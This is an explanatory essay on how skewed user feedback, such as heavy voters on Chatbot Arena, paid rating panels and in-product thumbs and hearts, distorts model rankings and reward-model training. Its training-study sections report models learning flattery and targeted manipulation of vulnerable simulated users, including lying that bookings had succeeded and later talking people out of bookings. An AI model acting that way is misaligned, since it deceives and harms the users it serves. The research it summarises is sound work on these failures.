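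Anthropic lowered Claude's default reasoning effort from high to medium as a compromise. Users had complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and Anthropic's tests had found the medium setting slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. After other complaints, Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting. Most users left it at medium, but the company restored the high default after more customers objected.

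The people who left the setting alone may have been satisfied, or they may have ignored the notices. The same is true of ChatGPT subscribers who kept the default instead of selecting GPT-4o. People who do difficult programming would have had more reason to notice the lower setting, but Anthropic did not publish who complained or how often they used the tool.

### How Anthropic separated faults from rising expectations

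People can also complain that a model has become worse because they now expect more of it. Rising expectations should build gradually and affect people whichever server handles their requests. A software fault usually starts on a particular date and affects only some users or features. Anthropic looked for these differences.

Some symptoms were obvious once engineers knew of them, such as Thai characters in English answers, which a change in users' expectations cannot cause. To check the word limits, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests on the same models with and without individual lines of their instructions. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which users' expectations cannot explain because the runs were automated. The company also found that people who used Claude directly through its programming interface were unaffected, which suggested that the problem was in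 the surrounding software.

In 2025 Anthropic suspected that one bug had affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there, and it removed the responsible code as a precaution. Even a confirmed fault does not account for every complaint made while it was active. If 6% of affected users and 4% of comparable unaffected users complained in the same week, the fault would explain about a third of the complaints from affected users. Anthropic did not publish the complaint rates needed for this calculation.

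Outside measurements don't settle how serious the decline of 2026 was. Nolan reports that the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and task completion. The code-security firm Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks with Opus 4.7, against 51% with the older Opus 4.1. These figures measure different things, and a comparison between models could miss a fault in the software around them. Anthropic's 3% came from a single test of the word limits, so it doesn't estimate the combined effect of all three changes.

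Nolan quotes a user who responded to Anthropic's explanation by writing that Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days. That user may have encountered a fault that Anthropic had not found, or may have trusted the tool less and watched it more closely. Nolan also describes widespread speculation that Anthropic had degraded Claude to save computing power. The company denied ever doing so intentionally, although it had lowered the default effort partly to reduce waiting times and make users' usage limits last longer.

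The detail in a complaint helps developers more than its tone. Anthropic credited people who used its feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Developers can tell from a falling thumbs score that something is wrong, but not that Claude becomes forgetful only after a session has been idle for an hour. Regular users are better placed to notice such patterns, and developers can check them without deciding whether those users are typical.

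### From cases to frequency

These cases show that a version can do well in tests and still provoke serious complaints, and they show several ways this can happen. They can't show how often it happens, because OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts in response to user protests, so updates that satisfied people both early and late are missing. A company is also more likely to publish a postmortem when it has found a fault than when it has investigated complaints and found nothing.

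Even OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o do not give a simple rate at which early ratings and later reactions disagree. OpenAI withdrew only one of them, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version returned as the default without a comparable protest. The absence of an outcry is therefore weak evidence that an update went well. To estimate that rate, a developer would need to record the early ratings for every update and ask the same users again months later, whether or not anybody had complained.

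## Who votes, who answers and who is paid to rate

Companies choose which of their own results to publish, so outsiders who want to compare models rely on judgements from elsewhere. Some come from public websites where visitors vote between models, and others from people researchers recruit and pay. The data are often public, so outsiders can sometimes check who supplied them.

### How blind votes become a ranking

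The best-known voting site is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors ask their own questions and make side-by-side choices between two unnamed models, with the option of declaring a tie. To turn many such votes into a ranking, analysts often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = β(A) / (β(A) + β(B))

The analyst then looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. If A has a strength of 4, B of 2 and C of 1, A should beat B in two thirds of votes and C in 80%, even if nobody has compared A with C.

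Elo, a rating system from chess, instead updates the ratings after every vote. If two models both have 1,000 points, a typical setting moves 16 points from the loser to the winner. A model gains more points for beating a higher-rated opponent.

Neither method takes account of who voted. Every vote counts equally, so these rankings resemble a conversation-weighted average.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Its operators showed visitors more pairs of similarly strong models, because it takes more votes to tell these apart. A small group of active voters could also reverse the order of these pairs most easily.

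### A few people cast many of the votes

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, examined an early public dataset from the site, which *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) dates to April–June 2023. Only 115 of its 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times. These 115 people had asked an average of 59 different questions each. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) gives the size of the whole dataset as 33,000 conversations, so if each question led to one vote, their share was

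115 × 59 / 33,000 = 6,785 / 33,000 ≈ 21%

Fewer than 1% of the voters supplied about a fifth of the data. The real share may be slightly higher, because some people may have voted more than once on the same question. Everyone else cast about two votes on average. The most active person asked 380 different questions, casting about as many votes as 190 of the others combined.

Suppose the 115 active voters prefer model A to model B 75% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. A would win with 51% of the votes, but it would lose with 45% if each person counted once. Other open projects have had the same imbalance. For example, a small number of power users supplied a significant share of the data in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a collection of conversations and ratings for training chatbots.

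Frequent voters are not necessarily regular users of AI models. Someone who votes 60 times in three months may be a hobbyist who enjoys testing models, while a programmer who uses Claude every working day may never have visited the site. The votes don't show how often people use chatbots elsewhere or when they started using them.

### Whether active voters really disagree

Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each of the 115 people and compared each ranking with the pooled one, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With Elo, the correlations averaged 0.43 and ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. With Bradley–Terry, they averaged 0.04, and 57% of people had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that the pooled ranking is a poor guide to what most individuals prefer.

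Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Each vote compares two of the dataset's 20 models, so someone with 59 votes has seen each model about six times. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A win rate based on six comparisons is typically off by about 20 points, so this person's ranking would have a correlation of about 0.6 with the true ranking. For someone with 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.4. On these assumptions, noise could explain much of the gap between 0.43 and perfect agreement.

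The Bradley–Terry result is even harder to interpret. If a model wins every comparison in which a person sees it, the method gives it infinite strength, so one lucky win can put a model at the top. Elo raises a model's rating only slightly after a single win. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, but it may just be more sensitive to chance.

The researchers' confidence interval for the Elo average, 0.39 to 0.48, doesn't resolve this because it measures uncertainty about the average across people, not about each person's ranking. A more direct check would split each person's votes in half at random and rank the models from each half. If one person's two rankings agree no better than the rankings of two different people, there is no sign of individual taste. The researchers report that people's topics and writing style help predict their rankings,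 which suggests some of the disagreement is real.

None of this shows whether frequent voters as a group disagree with people who voted once or twice. An analyst could test that fairly well with the same dataset by pooling the votes of the 115 people, pooling everyone else's, and comparing the two rankings. Each ranking would be based on thousands of votes, so noise would be a much smaller problem.

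### A voting site that knows nothing about its voters

The French government runs a similar site, mainly for French speakers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it collected more than 250,000 votes between its launch in October 2024 and February 2026. Visitors don't need an account, and the site gathers no information about their age, occupation or education. This makes it easier to take part and protects visitors' privacy, but analysts cannot reweight the votes to match the population because they don't know which group any vote came from.

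The site identifies visitors only by short-term session numbers, so analysts can't reliably tell whether 50 votes came from one person on different days or from different people. They couldn't repeat the Chatbot Arena calculation here.

Termignon and colleagues believe that the site's visitors are more interested in AI than the general public. They also expect people to avoid work-related or confidential questions, because the site may publish what they type. A lawyer who uses a chatbot every day might therefore vote on a question about cooking, and that vote would be weak evidence of how well the models handle legal work.

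The mix of voters can also change quickly. A national digital-skills programme has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the site's operators expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026. If one in ten voted once, they would add 150,000 votes, more than half the number the site collected in its first 16 months. A model popular with students might then rise in the ranking.

*Search Arena* (2025) describes similar swings on a part of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Traffic rose around major model updates and platform announcements and fell at weekends. Only about half of the 24,000 conversations the researchers kept included a vote, so the results depend on both who visited and who chose to vote.

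### Panels that record who is answering

Researchers who recruit their own participants can ask them how they use AI. An early example is PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants talked to some of 21 models about topics of their choice and rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

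The rankings depended on who took part and what they discussed. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes, GPT models ranked much higher than in PRISM. They suggest that the difference could come from the participants, their incentives, or the topics, since Arena's visitors asked more about programming and other practical tasks.

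Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They took the model that 100 people from a single group, such as men, rated highest and checked how well it suited others. It tended to suit people outside the group less well than a model chosen by a representative sample did. A developer that relies on regular users' ratings might likewise choose a model that suits occasional users less well.

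PRISM can't show whether daily users dislike long answers more than others do, because the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. It also included few daily users. When the researchers asked the 1,500 participants how often they used language models, about 7% (roughly 105 people) said every day, 21% every week and 20% every month. The researchers found that samples of 100 gave noisy rankings, with little to separate the top ten models.

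A record of how often someone uses AI models can also go out of date. *PRISM-X* (2026) recruited 530 of the original participants again in 2025 and found that they were generally using language models more often. Someone whom PRISM recorded as an occasional user in 2023 may since have become a regular user. Researchers could use both sets of answers to compare people whose use had grown with people whose use had stayed the same, but they would have to allow for the roughly two thirds of the original participants who did not take part again.

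### What demographic balance leaves out

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a later evaluation with a much larger panel, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. The researchers set quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

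The HUMAINE dataset contains 119,890 judgements, five per comparison. That is about 24,000 comparisons, or barely more than one per participant, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the results as they can on a voting site.

Petrova and colleagues ranked the models with a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties. It gives each model an overall strength and adjusts that strength for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. They weighted the groups by their census shares. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Rankings varied most by age. A model's position in an age group differed from its overall position by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

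Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a shift of two or three places may reflect a small difference in preference. But the comparisons by ethnicity and politics have the same problem, and age still had a larger effect than either, which makes the age effect more convincing.

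The age difference could partly be a difference in experience with AI. If younger participants used chatbots more often, a model that appeals to regular users would rank higher among them even if age itself had no effect. The ranking method can't separate age from experience because it doesn't adjust for how often or how long people have used AI. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which analyses a later version of the data, also uses only the demographic groups.

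A panel can match the census and still contain too many regular chatbot users, since people who join online panels may use AI more than other adults do. Weighting by age wouldn't correct this if the panel had too many regular users in every age group.

Even a representative sample can express a preference only if the available answers differ. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, in samples that matched each population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. The researchers selected answers that reflected different values, and people's preferences among them varied widely. By default, 21 leading models gave English answers that fitted only 41% of those preferences. When the researchers drew four ordinary answers from a model, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer reflecting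 traditional values, or none emphasising economic and physical security. The same could happen with style. If both answers in a comparison are long and chatty, someone who wants a short answer can't vote for one.

| Source | Characteristics of participants | How often they use AI | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena* | Anonymous | Unknown | Unknown |
| Termignon and colleagues (compar:IA) | Not collected | Unknown | Unknown |
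| Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (PRISM) | Detailed | Recorded | Not reported |
| Petrova and colleagues (HUMAINE) | Age, ethnicity, politics, country | Not used in the ranking | Not used in the ranking |
| Zhang and colleagues | Age, gender, education, region | Not used to balance the sample | Not used to balance the sample |

### How repeated rating can change a rater

Developers also pay people to rate answers regularly, and the work may change their judgement. Survey researchers call it panel conditioning when taking part in earlier rounds changes people's answers. Raters may respond less to opening compliments as they get used to them, and practice may make them better at spotting errors. But raters who earn a fixed sum per task might also learn to save time by picking whichever answer looks more thorough.

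Suppose 70% of new raters prefer a warm answer to a plain one, but only 50% of experienced raters do. In January everyone on the panel is new, so the warm answer gets 70% of the votes. By June, 60% of the panel is experienced, and the warm answer's share falls to 58%. New raters would still prefer the warm answer at the same rate as in January, but the developer might conclude that public taste had changed.

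To detect this, a developer could show the same pairs of answers to new and experienced raters in the same week. Survivorship bias could still distort the comparison, so the developer would also need to look at each person's earliest ratings, or decide at random who gets more work.

HUMAINE gave returning participants new pairs of models to prevent learning effects. This stopped them from recognising a pair, but they could still have learned what the questionnaire asks. Repeat visits were probably rare, though participants may have completed many other studies on Prolific. During the conversations, another AI model checked for low-effort messages and advised participants on how to improve them. This may have improved the data, but it could also have led participants to write in ways they normally wouldn't.

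Experienced raters can't substitute for regular users, because raters see many models briefly, whereas regular users know one or two well and depend on them for their own work. Paying regular users to rate answers doesn't fully solve this, because a paid session may not resemble their normal use. In HUMAINE, participants earned roughly £2.25 for a session of about 15 minutes. Most of the conversations (71.5%) were requests for information, and only 2.4% were for technical help. A programmer who normally spends the day debugging with a chatbot may well have asked it about football instead, in which case the study recorded a regular user's opinion of a task more typical of casual users.

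### Who uses ChatGPT's feedback buttons

Ratings inside a product avoid that problem, since people are judging answers to questions they actually had. But somebody has to choose to give them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating. The link was weak. Its Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was

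V = √(χ² / n) = √(13.689 / 497) ≈ 0.17

Here n is the number of people in the comparison, and χ² measures how far their answers differ from what we would expect if use and rating were unrelated.

Daily users may have had more opportunities to rate. Suppose an occasional user has had 10 conversations and has a 5% chance of rating each one, while a regular user has had 200 and has a 1% chance of rating each one. The regular user is five times less likely to rate any particular conversation, but has an 87% chance of having rated at least one, compared with 40% for the occasional user. The survey therefore can't provide the response rates that a developer would need to correct its thumbs score.

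The sample was also unusual. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and partly through Prolific, where they screened people on whether they had given feedback and accepted only those with at least ten completed studies and a high approval rate. Of the final sample, 76% had given a thumbs rating, and about half of those said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Usage logs from other chatbots suggest that ratings are far rarer, so these respondents either rated unusually often or overestimated how often they did. The researchers say their results don't generalise to all ChatGPT users.

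Frik and colleagues' results are more useful for understanding why people stay silent. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, 35% hadn't known that they could, 27% lacked the time or interest, and 22% were satisfied and saw no need. The researchers also found that feedback tools were often hard to find in the products they reviewed. This would affect newcomers more if people tend to discover the buttons through use.

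Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's design encourages quick, individual comments about performance and discourages discussion between users. Among the 152 people who had written comments, the most common motive was to contribute to AI development, and the least common listed motive was to raise a social or ethical concern. People who had used other AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, so written feedback probably overrepresents people with technical experience.

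At the time of the survey, users also couldn't change a rating after submitting it. If somebody gave a spreadsheet formula a thumbs-up on Monday and discovered on Friday that it was wrong, OpenAI would have kept the favourable rating and learned of the error only if the person reported it. People who rely on ChatGPT for ongoing work probably discover such errors more often than people who ask a question and move on.

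## How the weight given to each group changes the trained model

Training on judgements from an unrepresentative group changes the model itself. How much it changes depends on each group's share of the data and on how the reward model combines conflicting judgements.

### How a reward model combines conflicting judgements

A reward model trained on side-by-side choices usually uses the same Bradley–Terry formula that ranks models on voting sites. The reward model gives each answer a score u, and e^u replaces the strength β in the formula. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it.

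The formula gives each answer only one score, so it treats disagreement between people as random. If every regular user prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A, the reward model learns only how often A won. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. This usually includes who is choosing. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the others.

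At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance of beating each opponent, so it must also have more actual wins in total.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula. Answer A is the bare formula, B adds a short explanation, and C adds a long and friendly one. Regular users prefer A to B and B to C. Everyone else prefers B to C and C to A. If regular users supply a share w of the comparisons, the answers win at these rates:

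| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (formula only) | – | w | w | 2w |
| B (short explanation) | 1 − w | – | 1 | 2 − w |
| C (long explanation) | 1 − w | 0 | – | 1 − w |

A comes first only if 2w is greater than 2 − w, so w, the regular users' share of the weight, must exceed two thirds. In the invented chatbot, regular users were 10% of users but supplied 69% of conversations. B wins by 1.9 to 0.2 if the company counts each user once, but A wins by 1.38 to 1.31 if it counts each conversation once. Training on data weighted by conversation would push the chatbot towards giving everyone A, the answer that 90% of its users like least.

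When w is between one half and two thirds, the majority's favourite, A, loses. At 60%, A wins most of its comparisons with B, but B has the higher total (1.4 against 1.2) because it always beats C. The fitted scores would give A only a 42% chance of beating B. If the company tested only A and B, A would need just over half of the comparisons to win, so including C changes the winner even though C is nobody's favourite. The result depends on which answers a developer compares as well as on whom it asks. Real products don't show every pair equally often, so the two-thirds threshold won't apply exactly to them.

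Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the regulars in the 60% case pretended to like C more than B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A, their favourite, would win. This would take coordination, but an organised group of users might manage it.

Comparisons also don't show how strongly each person prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they may need to afford college. Similarly, a regular user may depend on a format that everyone else likes only slightly less than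 a friendlier one. The researchers prove that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit by using comparisons alone.

A reward model trained on thumbs ratings or hearts estimates how likely an answer is to get a reaction. If the model has no information about who is reacting, its estimate approaches the average rate across the messages in its training data. People who send more messages therefore have more influence on the estimate, as in a conversation-weighted average.

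### More weight on hearts

In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, one kind of feedback. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared the versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
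|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model, which Meta trained on paid annotators' choices. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, though their answers were about as long as before. People who use the chatbot for practical tasks may therefore have lost some helpfulness and gained little, but Han and colleagues did not break down helpfulness by type of use.

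The test measured hearts per prompt, so somebody who sent 100 messages counted 100 times. The significance calculation also treated every message as independent, although messages from the same person tend to be alike. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than reported. The 28% rise would probably remain significant after a correction, but the 9.7% rise was only just significant (p = 0.034) and might not.

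New users had a particular influence on this experiment, because Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for their link to return visits and had checked that link only among new users. Long-standing users might express satisfaction in other ways.

### Changing the mix of users

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of users, whereas Meta changed only the weight of a signal. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in conversations with people simulated by another AI model. The simulator reported how each person felt at the end, and training made Qwen more likely to produce conversations that left people feeling better. In the standard set of 500 simulated people, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers changed this share to 0%, 12% or 50% without telling Qwen which people wanted this.

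They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers of the forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of these at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without any validation seekers left this figure almost unchanged, at 34–36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation seekers raised it by 3.1 or 4.4 points, depending on which AI judge labelled the replies.

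The chatbot also became more flattering to people who wanted candour, because other people had rewarded flattery. With the standard mix, the share of not-at-fault posters it cleared rose too, from 61% to between 67% and 78%. It could still distinguish them from at-fault posters as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often. Across the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation seekers, the share of at-fault posters it cleared was 13 percentage points higher than with the original model. Among at-fault posters who had explicitly asked it to be honest, the rise was 11 points.

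Suppose 40% of occasional users and 10% of regular users want validation, though nobody has measured the real shares. In the invented chatbot, these users would supply 37% of the training data if each user counted once, but about 19% if each conversation counted once. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, counting each user once would make the chatbot clear about 5 to 8 percentage points more of the people who are at fault.

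This is only a rough guide, because repeated runs with the same mix gave quite different results. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the rise was 13 and 6 points in two runs with the standard mix, and 11 and 21 points in two runs with 50% validation seekers. Simulated people may also reward flattery more consistently than real ones do.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, found that the mix of people giving feedback also affects a model's political opinions. They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback based on American survey answers. One copy's feedback came from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other copy had the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies chose different answers to 12% of the questions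 when the model was Mistral-7B and to 41% when it was Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of these differences could be chance, since the researchers didn't compare two copies trained on the same mix. But they ran the experiment five times with each of three models, and the copies differed in the expected political direction every time.

More feedback from the same lopsided audience made the copies disagree more. In a smaller experiment, they disagreed on 21% of questions when 10 simulated people gave feedback on each training question, and on 33% when 50 did. When both copies instead learned from the survey population as a whole, disagreement fell from 32% to 4%. The researchers ran each of these conditions only once, with a very small model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

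Törnberg and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which people choose the model that suits their politics and their feedback then pushes it further in that direction. Frequency of use could create a similar loop. If a company trains its chatbot mostly on regular users' feedback, occasional users may find it less appealing and leave, so regular users would supply even more of the data for the next version. This is speculative, and even the political loop has appeared only in a simulation.

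### When the model can recognise a group

A group's share of the data matters much less if the model can tell when it is talking to a member. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, including some from therapy-like conversations in which users discussed harmful plans such as drug use. Most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

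In this 2% case, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The average thumbs score would have gone up, so it would not have revealed the problem either. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one scenario, where a booking tool kept failing, it made the manipulation subtler. The chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began talking people out of making them.

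In the 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the chatbot became more lenient with everyone when it wasn't told what each simulated person wanted. In a second set of runs, the researchers gave it this information during training. It then cleared at least 96% of the at-fault posters who sought validation, and was stricter than the original model with the others. So a minority's preferences can change how a model treats all users if it can't recognise the minority's members, but the change can stay largely confined to them if it can. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included real users in their experiments.

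Regular users probably fall somewhere between these cases. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has plenty of evidence that somebody uses it often. Without memory, it has to rely on clues such as phrasing and subject. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues where the chatbot wasn't told what people wanted, people's opening messages predicted this with only 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

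### Training on what users say next

Few people rate answers with a heart or thumb, so some researchers train models on users' follow-up messages instead. The simplest method trains a model to favor answers that users praised over those they complained about. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the model Vicuna-7B with conversations from Chatbot Arena, its score on a test of long and complex requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Other combinations of model and data gave mixed results.

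Praise can be misleading. It tended to follow requests that were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the chatbot for doing something it should have refused to do. The AI model that sorted messages into praise, complaints and other messages was also unreliable. It was right only 55% of the time on conversations that the researchers had labelled themselves.

Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the original answers to address the complaints, trained Vicuna-7B on the results, and compared this with training on new answers written without the complaints. With data from WildChat, training on the rewritten answers raised the score on short questions from 6.4 to 6.9 but lowered the score on complex requests from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unstated wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely. Training on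 one person's complaint that an answer was too short might also make the model write longer answers for people who don't want them.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had more success with a similar method, but only after removing low-quality data. Their rewritten answers improved a model's win rate on a test based on real WildChat conversations by 23 points with this filtering and 2.5 points without it. They also excluded people with fewer than three conversations, because they had too little history to learn from, and people with more than 100, because their messages often came from programs. These rules make sense for cleaning data, but they also remove many occasional users and possibly some real people who use chatbots heavily.

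Jin and colleagues also trained one model on a few interactions each from 1,268 people and another on about the same amount of data from ten people with many conversations. The first model was better. This is the closest of these experiments to a comparison of regular and occasional users, but it varied the number of people as well as the amount of data from each, so data from 1,268 regular users might have worked just as well. They tested both models on conversations from 100 people who had at least ten each, so the result is also weak evidence of how well either model would suit occasional users.

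None of the training studies described here directly varied the relative weight of regular and occasional users. Zhang et al. and Törnberg et al. changed the mix of people, but those people were simulated and grouped by what they wanted or how they voted. These results make it likely that the weights would matter if regular and occasional users disagreed, but they can't show how much the two groups actually disagree.

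### What existing preference data reward

Developers also train on large collections of human choices, and these can differ in what they reward. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI model to grade how strongly answers in three such datasets agreed with the user. They then compared how often people had preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they had preferred the less agreeable one:

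| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Users are often right, so preferring agreement doesn't necessarily mean preferring flattery. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the view that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter people.

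The datasets differed most when users made moral claims that the grader considered wrong. Chatbot Arena's visitors preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. If a developer pooled these comparisons, the combined data would reward agreeing with such claims once more than about 9% of the comparisons came from Chatbot Arena. The exact threshold is uncertain because the second difference is so small, but a modest share of votes from one source could clearly change which answer the combined data rewards.

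The datasets differ in their questions and instructions as well as in who chose the preferred answers, so the contrast can't be attributed to the people alone. Other parts of training can also make a model more agreeable. When the researchers had an AI judge reward values such as supportiveness and empathy, a small model went along with wrong or unsupported claims about 3 points more often than when the judge de-emphasized those values. This happened without any human feedback, so changing the weight given to different users would not have prevented it.

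### Protecting the smaller group

A developer that knows which group each judgement came from can change what training tries to achieve. Let R be how well a model serves a group, on some common scale. Ordinary training on pooled data roughly maximises a weighted average:

w × R(regular users) + (1 − w) × R(occasional users)

A max–min objective instead maximises the lower of the two values. One way to do this is to keep increasing the weight of the group that the model currently serves worse. MaxMin-RLHF and group-robust preference optimisation, two methods proposed in 2024, follow this general idea.

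In the spreadsheet example, an answer could get 2 points if a group ranks it first, 1 if second and 0 if last. Regular users would then give A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and occasional users would give them 0, 2 and 1. The lowest score is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so B is the best answer under a max–min objective, whatever share of the data each group supplies. A company that used this objective would not need to decide whether to count users or conversations.

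This protection can greatly lower the other group's score. Suppose version X scores 80 with regular users and 50 with occasional users, while version Y scores 55 and 52. The max–min objective chooses Y, which gives occasional users 2 more points and regular users 25 fewer. Even an average that gave regular users only 10% of the weight would favour X, by 53.0 to 52.3. The comparison also assumes that both groups use the scale in the same way. If regular users are harsher judges, they will look worse served and receive extra weight that they don't need. A small group's score is also noisier, so training may respond to random variation.

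The developer also has to choose the groups. A company can easily find in its records how often and for how long each person has used the model, but dividing users this way would not protect a minority within either group, such as regular users who want long answers. Some preferences shouldn't be protected. If the 2% of simulated people who rewarded harmful encouragement were a separate group, a max–min objective based on their ratings would favour giving them that encouragement. The developer would still need separate standards for safety and accuracy.

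Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require group labels. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when people's judgements conflict. A developer can then favour answers whose low estimates are still acceptable. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to get around safety training. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A developer can use the method to see that people disagree about an answer, but not whether the two sides are regular and occasional users.

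### A different reward for each user

Another approach is to give different users different kinds of answers. Jin and colleagues used an AI model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. Of these, 50% seemed to want detailed answers, 36% seemed to want concise ones, and the rest had no clear preference. A single default length would disappoint many of these people, however the developer weighted their feedback.

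A personalised reward model scores an answer for a particular person. In Jin and colleagues' version, an AI model first summarises how somebody likes the chatbot to respond, based on their past messages. The chatbot then writes 64 candidate answers to a request, and the reward model scores them using that summary. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give someone with those preferences answers like the highest-scoring one, and less likely to give them answers like the lowest-scoring one.

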